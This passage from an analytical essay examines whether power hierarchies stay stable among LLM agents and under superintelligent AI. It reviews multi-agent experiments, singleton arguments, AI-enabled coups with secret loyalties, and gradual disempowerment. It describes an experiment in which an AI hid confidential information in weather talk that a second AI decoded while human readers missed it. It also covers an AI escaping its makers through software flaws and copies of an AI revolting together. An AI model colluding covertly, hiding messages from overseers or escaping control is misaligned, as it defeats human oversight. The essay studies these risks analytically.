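A manager with the power to punish had a much larger effect on at least one model. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) added speech, peers, government, wages, oversight and elections one at a time to a public goods game, running twelve experiments with six models. Grok's cooperation rose from 16% to 100% once a manager could punish it. Claude and GPT-4o cooperated reliably from the start, so an enforcer was much less necessary for them. This is close to Tegmark's account, in which a higher level is useful because some members would otherwise cheat.

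When all the agents came from the same model family, the first elected manager stayed in power indefinitely. The hierarchy could have been stable, but copies of one model also tend to reach the same judgement from the same facts. If one voter is content with the manager, the others probably are too, so the disagreement that could start a revolt may never arise.

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) reports 640 simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Groups of 8 or 20 agents harvested a shared stock, such as fish in a lake, for up to six cycles. The remaining stock grew by a random factor between 1 and 3, and the game ended if the agents took nearly everything. Candidates for leader proposed harvesting policies and the other agents voted. Across all the models, groups with elected leaders harvested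 55% more than groups without leaders and lasted 129% longer. The table shows results for GPT-4o in groups of eight, with prompts that encouraged honesty.

| Leadership | Total harvest | Cycles survived |
|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 |
| Permanent leader who values everyone's harvest | 221 | 5.8 |
| Permanent leader who wants more than the others | 101 | 1.1 |

Groups that held elections did better on average than groups with permanent leaders, because elections usually kept out bad leaders, but groups with a good permanent leader did better still. Results also varied between runs, and half of the groups with one candidate of each personality type exhausted the stock before the end.

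Part of the gain may have come from the candidates' restraint. The researchers gave four of the eight agents in the elected groups a leader's personality, and the altruists among them took only about half of a sustainable share. Groups without leaders contained no such agents. Their restraint probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because elected leaders also helped groups of 20, where only a fifth of the members were candidates. But the leaders had no way to punish anyone, so these groups weren't power hierarchies. The leaders worked more like Basu's focal person, who gives everyone the same plan to follow.

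*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) put leaders into Port of Mars, a game in which players must contribute to keep a colony alive. Faulkner and colleagues report that less altruistic leaders kept the colony going more effectively, perhaps because they pressed the others harder to contribute. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gave some of four agents an earlier turn or greater rights to a shared resource, and found that cooperation among equals didn't carry over to these unequal groups. The agents couldn't talk, punish or form coalitions, so the weaker ones couldn't resist the stronger.

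### Groups that nobody wants to leave

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studies how language-model agents sort themselves into groups. A group S produces a value v(S), which its members share equally. A division of agents into groups is Nash-stable if no single agent would rather switch to another group or be on its own. Groups cannot refuse newcomers.

Such a division doesn't always exist. In one example, a strong agent gets 0.85 alone and a weak one gets 0.25, but each gets about 0.32 if they work together, so the weak agent always joins the strong one, which then always leaves.

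Guo and colleagues prove that a stable division exists under four conditions:

- For any agent, two groups are either equally good or differ by at least some gap δ (here a difference in payoff, not a discount factor).
- Every move that benefits the mover also raises the total value of all groups.
- Replacing a member with a more capable one never lowers a group's value.
- Agents reliably recognise the better of two groups whenever the difference exceeds ε, and ε is less than δ/2.

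*Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions* (Cohen, 2026) discusses another sufficient condition for stability. A stable division into groups always exists if any two agents value each other's company equally and each agent's payoff is the sum of these values over its partners. Every move that benefits the mover then also raises the sum of the values within groups, which can't rise forever. This condition rarely holds in a hierarchy, because a ruler and a subject usually get very different amounts from each other.

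The tests used six agents, two each of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, in 2,400 attempts to form groups for answering questions. The resulting groups were stable in 42% of attempts when the agents simply stated a preference, and in 73% when prompted to work through each group's skills, value and coordination overhead. With that prompt, the share of stable attempts fell from 82% with four agents to 57% with ten.

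These figures describe what the agents said they preferred. The fourth condition failed in the tests, since δ was about 0.08 and ε was between 0.14 and 0.22. By the paper's formula and skill scores, each agent's payoff would be between 0.51 and 0.57 alone, at most 0.19 in a pair, and less in any larger group. The only stable division under these payoffs is for everyone to work alone, but the groups had about two members on average. The agents never received the payoffs, so they lost nothing by choosing badly. Guo and colleagues also tested only moves by single agents, so their tests leave out the joint plots that threaten rulers.

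### Teams with and without a coordinator

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five arrangements of AI agents, including hierarchies and flatter teams, in 260 experiments. Each experiment used a different combination of arrangement, model and type of task. The tasks included financial analysis, web searches and software repair. Every arrangement had the same total budget for reasoning.

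| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Extra turns compared with one agent | Spread of errors (one agent = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | – | 1 |
| Agents that never communicate | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 |
| Agents under a coordinator | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 |
| Agents that debate as equals | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 |
| Coordinator and debate | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 |

The coordinator caught more errors, but the hierarchy solved about as many tasks as the group of equals, in about as many turns. Performance depended more on the task than on whether there was a hierarchy. On financial analysis, which agents can divide up easily, a coordinator raised performance by 81% over a single agent, and debate raised it by 75%. On a planning task whose steps depend on one another, a coordinator lowered performance by 50% and debate lowered it by 42%.

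The number of turns grew roughly as the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling a team's size about triples the number of turns. Kim and colleagues predict 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. They conclude that with a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team has more than three or four agents.

A hierarchy might save more messages in a larger team. A coordinator with three workers needs three links, the same as three equals who all talk to each other. A coordinator with 64 workers needs 64 links, while 64 equals need 2,016. But in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), self-organising teams stayed almost flat as they grew from 4 to 64 agents, going only from one management level to two.

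These experiments measure efficiency, but they can't measure stability because the agents all work towards the same result. If every agent has the same payoff, any arrangement that maximises it is a Nash equilibrium. No group can gain by deviating together either, because the shared payoff is already as high as it can be. Workers and coordinators have no reason to steal from or exploit each other. The engineers also decide who is in charge, so even an inefficient hierarchy lasts as long as they keep it.

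### What a real test would need

An experiment that tests whether a hierarchy is stable needs agents with separate interests who are free to leave or conspire. Superiors must be able to punish them and must bear any loss from doing so. Otherwise, the experiment can't show whether the superiors' threats are credible. Researchers should also vary who can talk to whom, as Cason and Mui did with people.

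| Study | Separate interests | Members can leave or replace the leader | A superior can punish | Researchers varied communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, by taking property | No |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Yes | Yes, every round | No superior | No |
| Seyedin and colleagues | Yes | Yes, by election | Yes | Yes |
| Faulkner and colleagues | Yes | Yes, by election | No | Only whether prompts encouraged honesty |
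| Guo and colleagues | Only in stated preferences | Yes | No | No |
| Kim and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes |

Seyedin and colleagues come closest to testing the existence claim. Testing the growth claim would also require several hierarchies that can merge or split while the researchers make messages easier to send. None of the studies in the table did this.

### Human stories in the training data

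Even a well-designed experiment could mislead, because language models learn from human writing, which is full of hierarchies and revolts. GPT-3.5, the model used in *Artificial Leviathan*, had almost certainly learned about Hobbes in training, and the prompts included his word "commonwealth". The same problem affects results that look like strategic reasoning. The o1-mini agents often justified free-riding as the Nash equilibrium strategy, which is also the textbook answer to a public goods game.

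Talk about government is especially weak evidence. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) studied 27,269 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and counted nearly 100,000 mentions of governance within days, although nobody had set up a hierarchy. The study leaves open whether the agents were coordinating around shared beliefs or repeating patterns from their training data. Prompts can also supply such patterns. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026), which looks at how ranks of authority emerge, each agent's prompt contains a list of allies and adversaries and an instruction to plan whom to target.

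Other evidence suggests that human stories have limited influence. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that models respond to explicit instructions about authority but don't develop the deeper social reasoning that sustains human hierarchies. If agents simply imitated people, they should also have punished free riders as people do, but they didn't.

Hierarchies can also form among agents that could not have learned about them from human writing. *From Cooperation to Hierarchy* (2026) simulates agents that follow simple rules for finding food and partners. Agents with higher standing speak for their group more often, which raises their standing further. However, the researchers' rules already reward agents that get ahead.

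Researchers can test whether agents are following incentives or repeating familiar stories by using a game whose answer depends on an unfamiliar number. In the example of the producer, the guard and the ruler, an established hierarchy can last if the chance of another round is 60% but not if it is 40%. Agents that were repeating Hobbes's argument would probably obey in both cases, while agents that followed their payoffs would stop obeying at 40%. The researchers could then return to 60% and open a private channel between the producer and the guard, who would both gain by cutting out the ruler.

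## What the argument implies for superintelligent AI

Tegmark discusses power hierarchies to ask how they would be affected by superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Such AI might put one power in charge of the world or leave several. Nobody has observed superintelligent AI or a world government, so any answer is an extrapolation from theory.

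### Whether a world government would last

In chapter 4, Tegmark describes today's world as a multipolar equilibrium, with competing nations and companies at the top. He thinks technology is now good enough for a unipolar world, with a single top-level power, to also be a stable Nash equilibrium. His example is an Earth where everyone shares the same language, culture, values and level of prosperity, and where the nations form a federation and have police but no armies. He writes that our technology could probably coordinate such a world, although our present population might be unable or unwilling to switch to it.

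Today's separate states and the federation could both be equilibria, since a state that disarms alone today puts itself at risk, and a region that armed alone in the federation might face punishment. If people would prefer the federation but can't coordinate the change, it could last once it existed. If most would rather have separate states, they would have a reason to dissolve it together, and Nash equilibrium doesn't rule that out. The assumption of shared values also removes the disagreement over laws that limits the size of states in Spolaore's account.

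The most dangerous deviation by a single region would be to build an army in secret. Suppose the world has n equal regions, each with an income of 10. A region that arms without getting caught can take half of everyone else's income, a gain of 5(n − 1). If inspectors catch it in time, it loses its own 10. Arming is then unprofitable if the chance of getting caught is at least

(n − 1)/(n + 1).

This is 33% for two regions, 82% for ten and 98% for a hundred. Inspection has to be better in a world of many small regions because each region has less to lose relative to the prize. A hundredth of the world would have little hope of defeating the rest with conventional weapons, even if the rest had only police, but it might succeed with a large enough lead in AI. Superintelligence could therefore make a world government easier to coordinate but harder to keep stable.

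Regions could also deviate together. If the federation consisted of four nearly equal blocs under majority rule, Acemoglu and colleagues' model implies that three of them would exclude the fourth from power and then stay together. A constitution might forbid this, but the police would have to enforce it against the majority. The people who lost out would have nowhere to go. In Powers and Lehmann's model, followers tolerate greedier leaders when they can't leave safely, so a world government might be stable even if it treated many of its citizens badly.

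### One power or several

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and can control such things as taxation and the allocation of territory. It might be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Even a moral code could qualify, if its followers favoured one another so much that everyone else gained by adopting it. That kind of singleton would not be a power hierarchy, because nobody would need to direct anyone.

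Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He considers this "more likely true than not", partly because of the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international bodies. That trend is weak support, because the largest empires broke up in the twentieth century.

His other reasons don't depend on the trend. People might create a singleton to prevent arms races or a wasteful race to colonise space, perhaps after a catastrophe, as they founded the League of Nations and the United Nations after the world wars. Or a group with a decisive lead in AI might use it to stop anyone else from catching up. According to Tegmark, if an AI went from below human ability to far above it within days, its owners could take over before anyone copied it. If the same progress took decades, rivals would have time to catch up, and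 competition would remove the profits the leader needed to pull further ahead.

Bostrom adds that a singleton might be stable forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies prevented internal challenges. This is close to true by definition, since he counts something as a singleton only if it can prevent such challenges. Whether a real government could acquire that ability and keep it is an open question. He also sees the danger in permanence, since a bad singleton would not face the pressures that a bad state faces today from other states, which can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better example.

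Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter that argues for a multipolar future, objects that trying to create a singleton could start a war. Suppose a state would lose 100 if a rival took over the world and 60 in a war to prevent the takeover. It has reason to attack once it thinks a takeover is more than 60% likely, even if the AI it fears is impossible to build. This is a strong argument against racing for a decisive lead, but it doesn't apply to a singleton that already exists or to one that states create by agreement.

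The Foresight Institute would instead have many AIs keep one another in check. Its model is the United States Constitution, which divides power among institutions with conflicting aims and, according to the chapter, gives each official no more power than the job requires. An agent that is small compared with the rest has reason to uphold the rules because it depends on what the others do.

This resembles community enforcement, and it would fail if one agent outgrew the others or if several colluded. The chapter describes an experiment by De Witt and colleagues that makes collusion look feasible. They gave an AI unfavourable inside information about Microsoft, which it was not supposed to disclose, but allowed it to talk about the weather. When asked whether to invest, it wrote about clouds on the horizon. Human readers missed the meaning, but a second AI decoded it and changed its investment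 advice. AIs that are supposed to check each other might therefore communicate horizontally without their overseers detecting it.

### Machines in place of soldiers

Like Hume's sultan, every ruler so far has depended on people who could refuse to fight, to make arrests or to collect taxes. AI could remove this dependence, which would be a more fundamental change than faster communication or existing government surveillance.

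In the example of the producer, the guard and the ruler, suppose the ruler replaces the guard, who earned 2 a period, with a machine whose upkeep is 1. The ruler now keeps 3 of the tax of 4, but he bears the loss of 1 whenever the machine punishes someone. Punishing is worthwhile for him if 1 ≤ 3δ/(1 − δ), so the hierarchy is stable at any discount factor of at least 1/4, compared with 1/2 before. If the machine punishes automatically, this condition is no longer needed. There is also no longer a guard whose wage the ruler could withhold or whom the producer could bribe.

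Machines could also free rulers from having to choose between capable subordinates and loyal ones, a trade-off Egorov and Sonin describe, but only if a ruler could be sure whom the machines obeyed. Whoever trains or maintains the machines might be able to change whom they obey. Hurwicz's question of who guards the guardians would then apply to a few engineers instead of a large army.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group might exploit this. In a podcast interview about the work, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson says that coups without AI depend heavily on expectations, because officers who think nobody will resist have little reason to resist themselves. A coup with AI would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

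Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three sources of danger. A head of state could deploy military and government AI that is openly loyal to him rather than to the law. Someone at an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, which those systems might pass on to the successors they help design. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks.

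They recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, that outsiders audit AI systems for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions have access to the most capable systems. AI that refused illegal orders would restore some of the protection that soldiers now provide by being able to refuse. But soldiers differ, so some may refuse while others obey, and each refusal can encourage the next. Thousands of copies of one model would probably all obey or all refuse, so a single flaw in their training could decide the outcome.

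One objection is that other people could use their own powerful AI to resist. That is a good reason to share access, but it doesn't help if one group is far ahead. Another objection is that a leader who replaced his soldiers with AI would be defenseless against it if it turned out to have goals of its own. This might deter a careful leader, but a reckless one could leave everyone else defenseless too, because the people who might have stopped the AI would no longer be able to.

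Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, report that the American and Chinese presidents agreed to keep humans involved in military AI decisions when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The stability of a hierarchy depends partly on how many people are involved and whether they are free to refuse. If the rule were only that one human must approve each decision, the ruler could be that human. An agreement about military decisions also might not cover the police, whom rulers use against their own citizens more often than they use soldiers.

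### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose power even if nobody tried to seize it. Governments serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. That need has encouraged states to provide schools and extend political rights. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, every state could come to resemble an oil state, and its security forces could be AI systems that never refused an order.

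A government that doesn't need its citizens' work and can stop a revolt before it starts doesn't have to offer them much in return for obedience. The hierarchy could then be more stable than any in history while its human members got almost nothing from it.

Kulveit and colleagues think competition would push states in this direction even if their leaders didn't want it. A country that kept human officials and soldiers might fall behind one that didn't, and a company that kept human managers might lose its customers. The result would be a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each state automates because the others do. A singleton could prevent this, which counts in favour of Bostrom's view, but it would also have no foreign rivals that might restrain it.

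*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* raises two objections. The first is that because the process is gradual, people will understand it better as it unfolds, and they can use AI to help them respond. An attempted coup is more urgent because it may be too late by the time anyone notices. The second is that AI that shared our aims could govern better than selfish or incompetent people do, so refusing to hand over any decisions might be a serious mistake.

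Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the first objection. Companies that profit from replacing people would use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which would weaken the institutions people would need in order to respond. Noticing a problem also doesn't solve it if anyone who acts alone loses by it. They would presumably reply to the second objection that good government by AI still leaves people without a remedy if that government later turns bad.

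Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds the scenario implausible for a different reason. It includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that people would interpret what was happening, organise and fight back, and that the expectation of powerful AI could cause an upheaval before the AI arrived. This is a fair criticism, though Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest and explain why AI could make it ineffective. If they are right, opposition would need to come before AI replaces the workers a government depends on, because after that a general strike could no longer stop it.

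### The limit set by the speed of light

Better technology can't make messages travel faster than light. In chapter 4, Tegmark points out that a message takes about 0.1 seconds to cross the Earth and return. A small AI that performs one operation every billionth of a second would complete 100 million in that time. If each corresponded to a human thought lasting 0.1 seconds, the wait would feel like 10 million seconds, or about four months. He compares a request for permission from a planet-sized AI to a letter sent across the Atlantic in Columbus's day. An exchange with the Andromeda galaxy would take more than five million years.

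The delay formula used earlier for provincial governors roughly estimates how far a central AI could rule by threats alone. Suppose a subordinate AI would double its income by rebelling, and the centre can send a signal to disable it as soon as news of the revolt arrives. The table shows the greatest distance at which the subordinate would still obey, assuming it discounts the future according to the time it experiences.

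| Discount rate | Thinks at human speed | Thinks 100 million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a day | 34 light-days | 8,900 km |
| 7% a year | 4.7 light-years | 450,000 km |

At human speed and the lower rate, the centre could barely control the nearest star beyond the Sun, 4.2 light-years away. With the faster subordinate, its reach would end slightly beyond the Moon at the lower rate, and at the higher rate it couldn't control the far side of the Earth. Advances in AI could therefore make hierarchies smaller, because they speed up thinking while the speed of light stays the same.

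Patience could overcome this limit. A subordinate in Andromeda would obey if it discounted the future by less than about 0.000014% a year, and an AI that didn't discount at all would obey at any distance. There is no obvious reason for an AI to be as impatient as a person. But the subordinate would also have to be confident that the centre would still exist, and still want to punish it, millions of years later.

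Tegmark expects large minds to do most of their thinking locally, much as people blink before they are aware of an approaching fly. A mind the size of a galaxy could have only one thought involving all its parts every 100,000 years. A cosmic hierarchy would therefore have to delegate almost everything, so loyalty would be a problem at every level. Even a single AI spread across many computers would have what he calls a self-control problem, because it would need to keep its own parts from revolting.

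### What distant civilisations could trade

In Chapter 6, Tegmark considers what could hold a cosmic hierarchy together, starting with benefits. Trade on Earth depends on differences between places. In his example, producing a kilogram of silver takes as many resources as producing 300 kg of copper in one region, but only 100 kg in another. If the second region trades 1 kg of silver for 200 kg of the first region's copper, each gains the equivalent of 100 kg of copper. A superintelligence that could rearrange particles into any material would have no reason to ship either metal between stars, because it could make whatever it needed from local matter.

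Tegmark suggests that information would become almost the only thing worth sending over long distances. A central hub could offer its outlying nodes scientific answers, new technology, entertainment and a backup copy of their minds. The nodes could help the hub with non-urgent calculations. They might also cooperate on defence, or on moving matter to counteract the expansion of space.

Unlike goods, information can be given away and still kept by the sender. For the same reason, it is a weak basis for a hierarchy. Once a node has received an answer, the hub can't take it back, and the node can pass it on to others. To keep its position, the hub would have to keep producing answers that the nodes wanted and couldn't find sooner themselves. A node 1,000 light-years away waits at least 2,000 years for a reply, so it should ask only about problems that would take it longer than that to solve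 alone.

Proofs would be easier to trade than most information, because a node can usually check a proof much faster than it can find one. Trading entertainment or promises of future backup would require more trust. Friedman's argument that taxes on trade favour large states would no longer apply to goods, and the hub would find it hard to tax information that any two nodes could send each other directly. So the benefits of trading information might keep nodes across a galaxy cooperating without keeping a ruler in power.

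### Guards with a doomsday device

A hub could instead rely on threats. Rome stationed local troops in its distant provinces, and Tegmark imagines that a hub could do the same with guard AIs. It would keep the guards simple so that they were completely loyal. Each guard would only check whether its civilisation had obeyed the rules, for instance by delivering a monthly quota of proofs, and would destroy it if not.

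The weapon could be a white dwarf, the dense remains of a burnt-out star, which explodes if its mass exceeds about 1.4 times that of the Sun. The hub would place a white dwarf with slightly less mass than this near the civilisation, and the guard would add the remaining mass if a payment was missing. To threaten a whole galaxy, guards could make objects orbiting its central black hole collide. Gas from the collisions would fall into the black hole and could release enough radiation to make much of the galaxy uninhabitable.

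The scheme removes the delay, since the guard needs no instructions from the hub. It also makes the threat credible, because the guard attacks automatically. If the hub had to decide, it would hardly want to destroy a civilisation that might pay again next month, so the threat wouldn't be subgame-perfect. But this works only if the hub can't call off the attack, which means nobody can correct a mistake. If the hub could call it off, the civilisation might refuse to pay and wait for the hub to give in.

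Mistakes would be hard to avoid over such long periods. Suppose a guard checks once a month and, one time in a billion, wrongly concludes that a payment is missing. A civilisation as far from the hub as Andromeda is from Earth would have about a 6% chance of accidental destruction during a single exchange of messages. A hub with a billion guarded civilisations would lose 12 a year. A civilisation that understood this risk would have a reason to disable its guard even if it was willing to pay.

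It might well succeed, because a simple guard is easy to fool. Tegmark's chapter 4 describes how a superintelligent AI called Prometheus could escape from its makers by exploiting small flaws in ordinary software. A superintelligent civilisation might exploit similar flaws in a guard, forge the hub's messages or block the guard's sensors. A simple program can reliably check proofs, but not whether someone is secretly building a weapon. A more intelligent guard would be harder to fool, but the civilisation could bargain with it, as the producer did with the human guard.

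The hub might instead send copies of itself. These would probably stay loyal if they all wanted the same thing for the universe, such as the largest possible number of proofs, because they would have no conflict of interest and would hardly need guards. But if each wanted power for itself, they would be rivals from the start, however similar they were. They might even revolt together without exchanging a message, because each could work out what the others would conclude, so preventing horizontal communication would not protect the hub.

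Copies that start with the same goal could also come to have different ones. Each would learn different things and perhaps revise its aims, and the hub and a copy could not find out about each other's changes for thousands or millions of years. If the hub changed its goals, it might see a copy that kept the original ones as a rebel.

The expansion of space limits how long distant parts of a hierarchy can stay in contact. Tegmark estimates that dark energy, which drives this expansion, will push most galaxies out of one another's reach in about 100 billion years, unless wormholes (shortcuts through space) turn out to be possible. If both sides could calculate the date of the last useful message, cooperation that relied on future rewards could unravel backwards from that date, as it does in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round. The automatic guards would still destroy a civilisation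 for missing a payment, even once payments could no longer reach the hub.
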